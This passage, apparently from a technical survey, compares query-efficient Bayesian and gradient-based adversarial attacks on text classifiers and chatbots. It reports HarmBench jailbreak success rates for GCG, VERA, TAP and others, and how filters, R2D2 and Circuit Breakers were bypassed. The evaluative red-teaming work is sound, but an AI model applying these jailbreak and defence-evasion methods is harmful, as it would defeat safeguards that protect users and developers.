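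But PSO is easy to beat on that measure. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared search methods with the same permitted replacements and limits. PSO used on average 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, which keeps the eight best altered texts at each step and extends all of them. PSO's success rate was only 1.2% higher on average.

A wider search can also make attacks succeed more often without any Bayesian model. In Yoo and colleagues' test on short film reviews with WordNet synonyms, beam search fooled BERT 65.8% of the time and PWWS 58.2%, a gain of 7.6 points, but beam search used about 303 queries per successful attack and PWWS 71. In its own test, BBA had a similar gain of 6.3 points over PWWS and used fewer queries than PWWS. This is only indirect evidence, because the two papers set different limits on the altered texts and count queries differently,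 but it suggests that the main benefit of the Gaussian process is to reduce the number of queries.

Against an older neural network on news stories, BBA succeeded on 83.2% when it chose varied batches of four texts, but on only 73.5% when it queried one text at a time, which is below PWWS's 78.3%. Choosing the text with the highest expected improvement was evidently not enough on this target, and deliberate variety helped a great deal. On BERT the difference was small, 77.4% compared with 76.1%. The rule for choosing varied texts also relies on the Gaussian process, since it uses the posterior correlations between candidates.

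Lee and colleagues don't include a version of BBA without the Gaussian process. A useful test would keep the blocks, the one-word changes and the step that reduces the number of edits, but choose queries using a simple running average of how much each position had changed the score. If that version needed nearly as many queries as PWWS, it would show that BBA's lower query count comes from the Bayesian model.

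Yoo and colleagues note that researchers often change the search space when they propose a new search method, which makes it impossible to tell which change raised the success rate. One of their examples is the 2019 Metropolis-Hastings attack, which they left out of their benchmark because they couldn't replicate its results.

### Choosing test cases from a fixed pool

BBA starts with one text and looks for a small change that makes the target fail. A developer may instead have a large collection of realistic messages and want to know which ones cause failures without running the target on them all. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), two of whom had also worked on BBA, addressed this problem in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*. Their method, Bayesian Red Teaming, uses a Gaussian process to search a pool for messages that lead a chatbot to reply offensively.

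The kernel here compares embeddings that represent the meaning of whole sentences. The word-matching kernel wouldn't work, since the messages have different lengths and few words in common. If a message has produced an offensive reply, the model predicts higher scores for other messages with similar embeddings.

Left to itself, such a search would keep returning to variants of the first failure. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for repetition:

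value of message u = f(u) − λ g(u),

where f(u) is the judge's score for the reply, which is above 0 if the reply is offensive, g(u) measures the overlap in wording when u joins the failures already found, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Only f is unknown. The attacker can calculate g exactly without querying the target, so the penalty lowers the predicted mean and leaves the standard deviation as it was.

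For example, suppose a developer is looking for reviews that a film-review classifier mislabels, and two untried reviews have predicted scores of 0.3 and 0.2 with equal uncertainty. The first overlaps strongly with earlier failures (g = 0.8) and the second overlaps less (g = 0.3). If λ is 0.5, the predicted values are −0.10 and 0.05, so the developer tests the second review first. The method adjusts λ during the search according to how varied the failures have been so far. When it sets the value that a new message has to beat, it counts any score above 0 as 0, so one extremely offensive reply doesn't raise that value for later messages.

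The table shows how many of 20,000 queried messages made BlenderBot, an open chatbot from before 2025, reply offensively. "Ranking" means querying the messages that a classifier rates as most offensive in themselves, without feedback from the chatbot. In the last two columns, the Gaussian process also uses these ratings, and the method can replace a few words in each message.

| Pool | Random choice | Ranking | Gaussian process | Gaussian process with ratings | With ratings and edits |
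|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million messages written by the model Bloom | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 12.4% | 41.2% |
| 500,000 messages written by the model OPT | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 52.5% | 72.3% |
| ConvAI2, 116,000 messages from a dialogue dataset | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 4.8% | 45.0% |
| BAD, 63,000 messages from adversarial dialogues | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 57.5% | 66.4% |

The Gaussian process found far more failures than random choice in every pool. Ranking alone did almost as well as the combined method on BAD (57.2% compared with 57.5%) and equally well on ConvAI2. On the OPT messages, ranking found more than three times as many failures as the Gaussian process did without the ratings. Easily obtained prior information can therefore help more than learning from the target's responses.

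The two methods may have tied on ConvAI2 partly because few failures were left to find. If 1.1% of the messages in that pool cause failures, it contains about 1,300 such messages. Each method found about 960, roughly three quarters of them. No method restricted to the pool could have exceeded about 6%, and the edited version did so only by creating messages outside the pool.

Ranking may also benefit from the choice of judge. The same classifier scores both messages and replies, and its input when scoring a reply includes the message, so an offensive message could raise the score of a harmless reply. In a stricter test, Lee and colleagues removed every message that the classifier labelled offensive. On the remaining messages, the combined method succeeded 6.4% of the time on Bloom and ranking 3.1%, while both succeeded 3.4% of the time on ConvAI2. With edits, the rates were 15.6% and 21.2%.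 These failures are more worrying for a developer because the chatbot replied offensively to messages that seemed innocuous.

The method's successful messages usually overlapped slightly less in wording than those from ranking. On BAD, 50.2% of its queries succeeded, but this overstates how often the chatbot fails across the pool, because the method chose messages that were likely to work. Random choice gives a better estimate, 25.2%.

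### Query efficiency in newer attacks

GASP, from 2024, also applies Bayesian optimisation to attacks on safety-trained chatbots. It searches a continuous space of text representations instead of choosing directly among words.

Other recent attacks reduce the number of queries without using a Gaussian process. Greedy selection, which TextFooler uses, deletes each word in turn, so it needs 200 queries to find the most influential word in a 200-word review. Binary selection deletes each half of the text in turn and repeats this on the half that matters more. It takes about 16 queries for the same review but can miss an important word. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) combines the two methods by narrowing the text down to a short passage and then testing its words one by one.

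On long film reviews, their best version used 362 queries against a small relative of BERT, compared with 425 for greedy selection and 484 for binary selection. All three had success rates of 98% or 99%. Against Llama 3, used as a classifier, the saving almost disappeared. The version with the fewest queries averaged 415 and greedy selection averaged 430, both with a success rate of 98%.

Averages like these can leave out the queries used in failed attacks. Belde and colleagues count only successful attacks, as do Yoo and colleagues, while BBA's averages include failed ones. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of the reviews after 100 queries each and fails on the rest after 1,000 each. Its average is 100 queries if only successes are counted and 550 if failures are included.

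A trained attacker can look even more efficient because it makes most of its queries during training. *RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that suggests replacement words. The model needed 13 to 16 queries per text to reduce BERT's accuracy to about 2% or less on three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. TextFooler needed 60 to 86 and left accuracy between 4% and 10%. On one of these tests, BBA used 42 to 100 queries, depending on the source of replacement words. However, BBA worked under stricter limits, since it could only use listed replacements, whereas *RL-ATTACK* set no explicit limit on grammar.

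The count of 13 to 16 leaves out the queries used in training. Chen and colleagues consider this a minor concern because they train against cheap models offline. That is reasonable for an attacker who has a copy of the target, but someone attacking a paid service would have to count them. The training also saved fewer queries than the comparison with TextFooler suggests. An untrained version of the attacker needed 18, 14 and 32 queries on the three tests, while the trained one needed 13, 15 and 16.

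An attack that uses few queries can also have a low success rate. Against the chatbot GPT-5.4-mini, the trained attacker averaged 29 queries per request, and one judge rated 7.4% of the responses as unsafe. PAIR, which has a language model rephrase each request repeatedly, averaged 53 queries and reached 22.4%. Under a different judge, the trained attacker scored higher, at 16% compared with 3% for PAIR.

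A developer with an existing library of attacks must similarly decide how to use a limited number of attempts. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) examines how to choose the next attack. Past success rates provided a strong starting order, and feedback from the current target corrected that order when the target or its defence differed from earlier ones. The past success rates act much like a prior, and the feedback acts much like the observations that update it.

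*Chatter Attack* (Miao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing Bayesian optimisation with gradients. The attack aims to make a chatbot produce extremely long answers, which raises the cost of running it. With access to the weights, the researchers used GCG, a gradient-based method, and the answers became up to 31.5 times as long. Without that access, they used Bayesian optimisation with a kernel designed for text, and the answers became up to 18.5 times as long. These figures are the best results in a series of experiments, so the typical gap could be wider or narrower.

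## Attacking models whose weights are uncertain

So far, the target model has had one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network instead has a posterior distribution over its weights, derived from a prior and the training data.

To label a text x, the developer draws n sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions:

P(label | x) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(label | x, wᵢ).

Each set of weights acts as a separate network, and several researchers have claimed that averaging over these networks protects against gradient-based attacks. Most of the evidence comes from pre-2025 work on small image classifiers, so the figures are historical. But the dispute over this claim is largely about how to attack an average of networks, and the same problem arises with text.

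### What the attacker should average

An attack succeeds only if the prediction averaged over the sampled networks is wrong. The gradient of a single sampled network gives a direction for fooling that network, but this direction may be wrong for the others, so the attacker has to average gradients over many weight samples.

It also matters whether the attacker tries to raise the average of the sampled networks' losses or the loss of their averaged prediction. Suppose a Bayesian film-review classifier uses two networks with sampled weights, and the correct label is "positive". The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of "positive". The table compares two altered reviews, using invented numbers.

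| Review | p, network 1 | p, network 2 | Average p | Average loss | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.505 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Review A has the higher average loss because network 2 is badly wrong about it, but the averaged prediction is still "positive". Review B has the higher loss of the averaged prediction, and it flips the label. The gradient of −ln p is the gradient of p divided by −p, so at review A the average loss weights a slope in network 2 about 50 times as heavily as the same slope in network 1. An attacker using the average loss would mostly be changing the review to fool a network that already gets it wrong.

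### Two gradients that cancel

Averaging can also leave the attacker with no gradient at all. Let t be the position of a review's first word along a line in embedding space, with "great" at t = 0 and "gargantuan" at t = 1. Suppose the two networks give "positive" these probabilities:

p₁ = 0.9 + 0.3t − 0.6t² and p₂ = 0.9 − 0.3t − 0.6t².

At "great", the slopes are 0.3 and −0.3, which average to zero, so the attacker has no reason to change the word based on the gradient. But at "gargantuan", the probabilities are 0.6 and 0, which average to 0.3, and the label flips.

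The attacker can easily get around this obstacle by trying "gargantuan" or by computing the gradient slightly to one side of "great". At t = 0.1 the average slope is −0.12, so moving towards "gargantuan" lowers the probability of "positive".

### The vanishing-gradient argument

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proposed that such cancellation protects Bayesian networks in general. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this claim in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*.

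Bortolussi and colleagues assume that natural inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most grids of pixels look like noise, while pictures of handwritten digits lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions. If a network has zero loss everywhere on this surface, its loss doesn't change along the surface, so any gradient must point off it. The training data do little to determine how the network behaves off the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues show that for every infinitely wide network with zero loss and a given off-surface gradient, there is another with zero loss and the opposite gradient.

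The gradients cancel only if the posterior also gives such opposites equal weight. To prove that it does so on average, Bortolussi and colleagues use the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent normal priors becomes a Gaussian process, the kind of model that BBA uses to predict scores. Its average prediction at x is a weighted sum of kernel values k(x, xᵢ), one for each training input xᵢ. In the simplest case, the kernel depends only on the dot product, k(x, xᵢ) = g(x · xᵢ), and its slope in a direction v is

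g′(x · xᵢ) (v · xᵢ).

If all natural inputs lie on a flat surface through the origin and v is perpendicular to it, then v · xᵢ is zero for every training input. The average prediction therefore has zero slope along v. The proof extends to the kernels of most common network designs and to classification.

The result depends on three main assumptions:

- the network is infinitely wide;
- natural inputs lie on a flat surface;
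- the developer averages over the true posterior, not an approximation.

Bortolussi and colleagues expect the gradients to cancel approximately when these conditions hold only roughly. They stress that the result applies to the average, and that each sampled network may still be easy to attack. The result also covers only the slope at natural inputs. In the example above, the slope at "great" was zero even though a nearby word flipped the label.

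The argument has a further gap for text. Swapping one word for another often produces a text that somebody might naturally write, so the change may run along the surface instead of off it. The cancellation does not protect against changes along the surface, so robustness to them depends on the model's accuracy.

Bortolussi and colleagues trained networks in three ways. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples that approach the true posterior but is too slow for large networks. Variational inference needs less computation and approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. Ordinary training gives one set of weights. The researchers attacked each network with FGSM, which takes a single step in the direction of the gradient's signs, and PGD, which takes many small steps. The table shows accuracy on unaltered images and the share of images on which each attack failed.

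| Training | Digits: accuracy | Digits: FGSM failed | Digits: PGD failed | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: FGSM failed | Clothing: PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 37.6% | 33.4% | 89.1% | 51.0% | 41.0% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 62.3% | 50.8% | 86.2% | 62.2% | 58.1% |
| HMC | 91.4% | 87.6% | 86.4% | 82.8% | 66.1% | 63.9% |

The attacks failed more often when the method approximated the true posterior more closely, as the argument implies. The HMC networks were also the least accurate on unaltered images.

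Bayesian networks also did better against ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients but estimates them by making small changes to the input and observing the output. In the example above, a small step in either direction from "great" changes the average prediction by the same tiny amount, so ZOO could fail for the same reason as a gradient-based attack.

### Errors in the earlier tests

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the code behind the 2020 and 2022 papers and found three errors that weakened the attacks:

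- The attacks averaged the networks' loss gradients instead of using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss.
- Some raw scores were so large that the gradient became zero for many images, an accidental case of gradient masking. If two raw scores differ by 40, for example, the higher one gets a probability within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1, which a computer normally rounds to 1.
- The code applied softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, twice. With two labels, the second application turns probabilities of 1 and 0 into 0.73 and 0.27, so the attack was working on the wrong loss.

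The earlier papers reported that HMC networks kept 97% accuracy on digits under PGD. With the errors corrected, Feng and colleagues measured 2.2%. For variational inference, accuracy fell from a reported 93.8% to 0.07%. The 97% is higher than the 86.4% in the table above, so the figures evidently come from different experiments.

A separate Bayesian defence from 2021 had been tested against the gradient of one randomly chosen network. When Feng and colleagues attacked the average over networks instead, using standard attack settings, its accuracy under FGSM fell from 25.3% to 8.6%.

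They also trained new networks. The table shows the accuracy of a small image classifier before and after a 40-step PGD attack that used ten weight samples at each step.

| Training | Digits: unaltered | Digits: PGD | Clothing: unaltered | Clothing: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| Variational inference | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |

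These attacks could change each pixel two to three times as much as those of Bortolussi and colleagues. Feng and colleagues also found no significant difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks under smaller changes, so the larger changes don't explain the disagreement.

Feng and colleagues dispute that real networks come close enough to the infinite-width limit to be robust, though they don't contest the proof for the limit itself. Their evidence is strong for the networks they tested, but the HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and they leave open whether a larger one would do better.

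Other researchers have tried to build robustness into training. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) cites the favourable early findings but also changes the likelihood to account for attacks. It reports the first non-trivial robustness certificates for Bayesian neural networks. Feng and colleagues object that such methods depart from proper Bayesian inference and consider only attacks on accuracy.

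### Attacks on the stated uncertainty

A Bayesian network also estimates its own uncertainty, which a developer could use to reject suspicious inputs. A common measure is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is high if the individual networks are unsure or if they disagree. Reviews A and B both have an entropy of 0.69, about the maximum for two labels. All of B's entropy comes from the individual networks being unsure, while 0.62 of A's comes from disagreement between them.

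An attacker can look for an input that produces both a wrong label and low entropy. Feng and colleagues' attack uses 40 steps to produce the wrong label and another 40 to lower the entropy. They tested it on sets of images, half of them altered, and measured accuracy on the remaining images as a detector rejected a growing share. Averaged over all rejection rates, a perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%.

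On digits, variational inference scored 20.3%, meaning it tended to reject the unaltered images and keep the attacked ones. HMC scored 60.2% on digits, which is better than random, but only 41.3% on clothing.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, take this further. They dispute the premise that an attacker only wants to change the average prediction. In their first attack, the attacker chooses a target value G for any quantity that is an average over the model's predictions, such as the mean or the entropy, and minimises

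(μ(x′) − G)²,

where μ(x′) is the value of that quantity for the altered input x′. The gradient is 2(μ(x′) − G) times the gradient of μ(x′). Both factors are averages that the attacker has to estimate from samples. Using the same samples for both would bias their product, so the attack draws a separate set for each.

In the second attack, the attacker chooses a whole target distribution and minimises the KL divergence from it to the model's predictive distribution. The gradient contains one average divided by another, and estimating this ratio from a few samples also introduces bias. An attacker who uses one weight sample at a time ends up following the gradient of the average loss, which is the mistake Feng and colleagues found in the earlier tests. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by combining estimates based on different numbers of samples.

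Arce and colleagues' simplest test case is a linear model with two features, in which the outcome is −x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise. The data fill the whole plane, so gradients have no off-surface direction in which to cancel. An attacker who starts at (0, 0) can raise the predicted mean from about 0 to 3 by moving the input a distance of about 1.34. They also attacked models of real tabular data and a Bayesian neural network, and they describe the attacks on uncertainty as notably effective.

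### Tests on language models

*Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) reports an attack on a partly Bayesian version of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Zhang, Fan and colleagues, a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built the Metropolis-Hastings attack, put a probability distribution over the attention weights. These weights control how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. The model computes them for each text, so they are not the weights set by training.

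They used three attacks that don't need gradients: TextFooler; TextBugger, which also misspells words; and BAE, which uses BERT to suggest replacements. For each model, the table shows the share of 1,000 BAE attacks that failed.

| Task | Ordinary attention | Bayesian attention |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling short film reviews | 13.9% | 25.7% |
| Recognising paraphrases in news | 44.8% | 50.4% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 4.9% | 7.1% |
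| Deciding whether one text follows from another | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Recognising duplicate questions | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| Average | 29.6% | 32.4% |

Most of the gain comes from the film reviews; without them, the average would have risen by only about half a point. Against TextBugger, the average share of failed attacks rose from 23.5% to 28.0%. These are modest improvements on a model that is now obsolete, and about two thirds of the BAE attacks still succeeded.

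Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to randomness in the model. But when they label new texts, they replace the random attention weights with the weights' posterior means, so the attacks apparently faced one fixed network. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether gradients cancel when a language model averages over weight samples.

Newer Bayesian methods make such averaging practical for large language models by building on LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and keeping the original weights fixed. Only the added matrices need a distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports accuracy gains of up to 4 points over standard LoRA on commonsense reasoning tests, and better-calibrated probabilities on some of them. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) averages predictions over ten random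 samples.

Good calibration on ordinary texts doesn't imply robustness to texts chosen by an attacker. To test a model that averages predictions over ten samples of its weights, an attacker would need to compute the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss, which takes about ten times as much computation per step as attacking a single network.

### When the defender is uncertain about the attacker

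Adversarial risk analysis puts the probability distribution over the attacker. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this approach could model how attackers and defenders of language systems respond to each other. Naveiro and Ríos Insua have also worked on the approach.

The defender assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want, know and be able to do. The defender then works out how each possible attacker would best respond to each available defence, and chooses the defence with the lowest expected loss.

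Suppose the developer of the film-review classifier can afford a spelling checker or extra training on synonym swaps, but not both. The table gives invented probabilities that an attack succeeds.

| Defence | Misspelling | Synonym swap |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling checker | 10% | 60% |
| Training on synonym swaps | 50% | 20% |

A developer who plans for the worst case would choose the extra training, because attacks succeed at most 50% of the time against it and up to 60% of the time against the spelling checker. But suppose the developer believes that 80% of attackers only know how to misspell words, while 20% can do either and will choose whichever works better. With the spelling checker, the expected success rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%, or 20%. With the extra training it is 50%, because both kinds of attacker would use misspellings. The spelling checker is the better choice as long as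 fewer than 80% of attackers can do both.

The developer can measure the success rates in the table by attacking the classifier. But the developer has to use other evidence, such as records of past attacks, to estimate the proportion of attackers who can swap synonyms.

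## What direct comparisons show about robustness claims

A low attack success rate can mean that the target is robust or that the attack is weak. Running a different kind of attack on the same target can help a developer tell which. For chatbots, the most direct comparison of a gradient-based attack with a Bayesian one is between GCG and VERA, the sampler that Lochab and colleagues trained by variational inference.

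### How GCG and VERA differ

| | GCG | VERA |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Weights | Responses only |
| Objective | Make a chosen opening of the reply probable | High judge scores from natural, varied texts |
| Texts within reach | The request plus added tokens, usually gibberish | Fluent texts that the attacker model can write |
| When it stops | After a fixed number of steps | At the first text that the judge accepts, or at the end of the budget |
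| Cost per behaviour | About 256,000 candidate texts scored | Up to about 320 full responses, plus training of the attacker model |
| Output | One text | One text and a partly trained sampler |

Few of these differences follow from Bayes' rule. The gradient-guided version of the 2019 Metropolis-Hastings attack is both gradient-based and Bayesian, while TAP is neither. In TAP, a language model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones and revises them, using only the target's responses. If VERA succeeds where GCG fails, it may be because VERA writes fluent text, not because it approximates a posterior.

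The budgets of GCG and VERA are hard to compare. GCG tests a total of 256,000 candidates in HarmBench's standard configuration, which *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) also uses. That is 800 times VERA's limit, but GCG only calculates the probability of a short opening for each candidate, while VERA needs a full response and a judge's score. Mazeika and colleagues put GCG's running time at 20 minutes per text on a model with 7 billion parameters. An attacker who pays for each query would find VERA far cheaper, but a developer with spare hardware would care more about running time.

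### Results on HarmBench

The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours. All eight models predate 2025, so the figures are historical. TAP-T reuses texts that TAP found on GPT-4. A plain request is the behaviour with no attack applied.

| Target | GCG | VERA | Best other attack without gradients | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.5 | 10.8 | 9.3 (PAIR and TAP) | 0.8 |
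| Llama 2 13B | 30.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 (PAIR) | 2.8 |
| Vicuna 7B | 65.5 | 70.0 | 66.0 (AutoDAN) | 24.3 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 61.5 | 64.8 | 58.5 (TAP-T) | 18.8 |
| Orca 2 7B | 46.0 | 72.0 | 71.0 (AutoDAN) | 39.0 |
| R2D2 | 5.5 | 63.5 | 60.8 (TAP) | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | – | 53.3 | 47.5 (TAP-T) | 33.0 |
| Gemini Pro | – | 48.5 | 38.8 (TAP) | 18.0 |

VERA beat GCG on four of the six open models, although Lochab and colleagues write in their paper that it did so on five of seven. Averaged over the six, VERA's attack success rate was 50.4% and GCG's was 40.2%. Nearly all of that lead comes from R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG. Without R2D2, the averages are 47.7% and 47.1%.

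Some of the other differences could be due to chance. With 400 behaviours, an ASR of about 65% has a margin of error of nearly 5 points, which is more than VERA's lead on Vicuna or Baichuan. VERA also beat every other gradient-free attack on all eight models, but by as little as 1 point. The figures for those attacks are identical to those Mazeika and colleagues published. To save money, they had replaced the commercial models inside some attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, with an open one, which they acknowledge may have weakened the attacks.

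The choice of behaviours also affects the success rate. A quarter of the 400 ask for copyrighted text, and the judge counts a success only if the model reproduces it. On Vicuna, GCG succeeded on 90% of the standard behaviours and 80% of those with extra context, but on only 2% of the copyright ones. Its overall rate of 65.5% is therefore close to 75%, the most any attack could achieve on a model that can't reproduce the copyrighted text.

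On a different set of 50 requests, scored by a judge that looks for keywords, VERA did better than GCG on Llama 2 7B, reversing their order on HarmBench. VERA succeeded on eight requests (16%) and GCG on five (10%). These numbers are too small to overturn the HarmBench result, but a developer who had seen only this test would have wrongly picked VERA as the stronger attack on that model.

Comparisons like these are hard to repeat on the strongest current models, because most are closed and only their developers can compute gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2026 ranking includes Gemma 4, but it covers optimisers such as GCG, not trained samplers.

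### R2D2 and Llama 2

Mazeika and colleagues trained R2D2 to output a fixed refusal instead of the response opening that GCG is designed to make more likely. GCG then failed on all 200 standard behaviours, while TAP succeeded on 76.5% of them.

Over all 400 behaviours, GCG succeeded less often against R2D2 than plain requests did, and those succeeded 14.2% of the time. The text GCG adds evidently made requests less likely to work, perhaps because R2D2 had learned to refuse requests containing gibberish.

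Seven of the attacks in HarmBench optimise an added string token by token, and none of them succeeded more than 5.5% of the time on R2D2. GBDA, one of the seven, learns a probability distribution over texts but succeeded only 0.2% of the time, so learning a distribution doesn't help if it covers the wrong texts. Fluency explains much of the gap between GCG and VERA, but fluent text alone wasn't enough. Requests that a language model wrote without feedback succeeded 7.2% of the time, and jailbreaks written by people 13.6%. The attacks that did well mostly combined fluent text with feedback from a target.

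Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern when they tested R2D2 in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. GCG had an attack success rate of 7.8%, compared with 59.9% for PAIR and 68.7% for TAP-T. R2D2 did resist GCG, but that resistance didn't carry over to attacks written in ordinary language.

The pattern is reversed on Llama 2 7B, where human-written jailbreaks succeeded 0.8% of the time, TAP 9.3% and VERA 10.8%, but GCG 32.5%. According to Mazeika and colleagues, Llama 2's developers trained it against several rounds of attacks by human testers, who presumably wrote fluent text. Each model may therefore resist the kind of text its developers trained it on, though two models are too few to establish this.

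VERA is also particularly weak against models that refuse almost everything. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker model has little to learn from when every text in a batch gets a similarly low score. This resembles gradient masking, because the attack loses the signal that guides it even though failures still exist. A developer who had run only VERA on Llama 2 7B would have missed most of the failures that GCG found.

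### Tests with added defences

Lochab and colleagues also tested the attacks against two defences. A perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability. Circuit Breakers trains a model so that starting a harmful response disrupts its internal processing. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Attack | Vicuna 7B | With perplexity filter | Llama 3 8B | With Circuit Breakers |
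|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 65.5 | 21.5 | 34.0 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 66.0 | 48.8 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| VERA | 70.0 | 58.9 | 38.3 | 9.6 |

With the filter, GCG kept a third of its success rate and VERA kept 84%. This is expected because VERA's prior already penalises improbable text and GCG's objective doesn't. AutoDAN isn't Bayesian but still kept 74%, because it starts from human-written templates.

The filter test was not adaptive, so the 21.5% measures how often ordinary GCG texts get through. It doesn't show how well the filter would withstand a gradient-based attack designed to pass it. An attacker who knew about the filter could create one by adding a penalty for improbable text, like GBDA's, to GCG's objective.

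The ranking changed with three further defences. VERA's texts got past Llama Guard most often, 17.5% of the time, compared with 5.1% for GCG. Against SmoothLLM, which randomly alters characters, AutoDAN led with 95.0%, ahead of VERA at 58.8% and GCG at 41.8%. Against RA-LLM, which deletes parts of the text, GCG reached 3.8% and VERA 2.5%. These percentages are consistent with samples of about 80 texts per attack, so the RA-LLM results would be three texts for GCG and two for VERA.

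Circuit Breakers acts on a model's representations, the lists of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Zou, Phan and colleagues trained the model to make its representations of harmful responses as unrelated as possible to the original ones, while leaving those of ordinary conversations unchanged. In their own tests on Llama 3 8B, this reduced GCG's ASR from 44.5% to 2.5% and PAIR's from 18.7% to 7.5%. VERA's 9.6% is not much higher than PAIR's 7.5%, even though PAIR has no posterior, but the two figures come from separate tests.

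They also tried an embedding attack, which uses gradients to adjust the numbers that represent the input, without requiring the result to match real words. It succeeded 9.6% of the time on Llama 3 and 15.7% on Mistral. A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) repeated this attack with a better optimiser and starting point in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, and its ASR rose to 51.7% on Llama 3 and 57.2% on Mistral. When they also sampled 20 responses per request during the attack, the ASR reached 100% on both models.

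This threat model is much stronger than the one for GCG or VERA. The attacker needs the weights and must be able to give the model embeddings directly instead of text, so Schwinn and Geisler consider the attack relevant mainly to open models. The attack also had a 100% success rate on three models without Circuit Breakers, so it can't be used to tell a defended model from an undefended one.

The result contradicts Zou, Phan and colleagues' claim that their training removes a model's ability to produce harmful outputs, but it doesn't prove that any real text would trigger those outputs. In the earlier film review example, an equal blend of "great" and "grand" flipped the label, but neither word did so alone.

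### What inference adds to plain sampling

VERA's attack success rate was 94%, compared with 48.5% for best-of-N sampling, which draws from the untrained attacker model. This suggests that inference contributed substantially to VERA's success, beyond the effect of a good attacker model and many attempts. Lochab and colleagues don't name the target or the behaviours, but the test was evidently easier than HarmBench, where VERA never exceeded 72%.

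If every behaviour were equally hard, best-of-N's result with 320 texts would mean that about one text in 480 works. Best-of-N would then need about 1,360 texts to reach 94%, more than four times as many. In practice, the behaviours it misses are probably harder than the rest, so it would need even more.

However, training isn't necessarily Bayesian. Without its KL penalty, VERA is ordinary reinforcement learning, and its ASR was still 76.5%. If all the runs used the same behaviours, learning from feedback raised ASR by 28 percentage points over plain sampling, and the prior raised it by another 17.5.

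The researchers didn't try a penalty weight of exactly 1, so even this doesn't test the true posterior. A more informative test would compare VERA with a simple search that uses the same attacker model, judge and number of texts, but repeatedly keeps the best texts and generates variations on them. TAP works roughly like this, and on R2D2 it came within 3 points of VERA.

### From failed attacks to a robust model

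Developers often argue that a model must be robust because attacks on it failed. The argument needs four premises:

- the attacks could have produced the texts that make the model fail;
- their search was good enough to find them;
- the budget was large enough;
- the judge would have recognised a failure.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a film review has a permitted rewording that the classifier mislabels. If there is one, the attack has an even chance of being able to produce it at all. If it can, each run has an 80% chance of finding and recognising it. One run would then miss an existing failure with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. After a failed run, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the review is safe as

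0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%.

| Failed attacks | Probability that the review is safe |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One run | 62.5% |
| Two runs of the same attack | 65.8% |
| Unlimited runs of the same attack | 66.7% |
| One run each of two attacks with independent reach | 73.5% |

Repeating the attack soon stops helping, because more runs can't find a rewording that the attack can't produce. A second attack that reaches other texts is more useful than any number of repetitions. For example, R2D2's developers would have learned little about how it handles requests in ordinary language by running GCG for longer.

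VERA is also limited because it can only find texts that its attacker model can write. When Lochab and colleagues replaced the Vicuna attacker with Llama 3 and kept the same target, the attack success rate in their ablation fell from 94% to 85%.

The clearest evidence about search quality comes from Geisler and colleagues, who kept GCG's search space but changed its objective. Standard GCG relies on the chatbot continuing as it began, but in one example the opening had a probability of over 60% and the rest of the response was harmless. Their version maximises the judge's average score over the target's responses. If the judge is calibrated, this average is P(failure | x). VERA uses the same likelihood but adds a prior.

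| Target | GCG, standard objective | GCG, new objective |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 86% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 23% |

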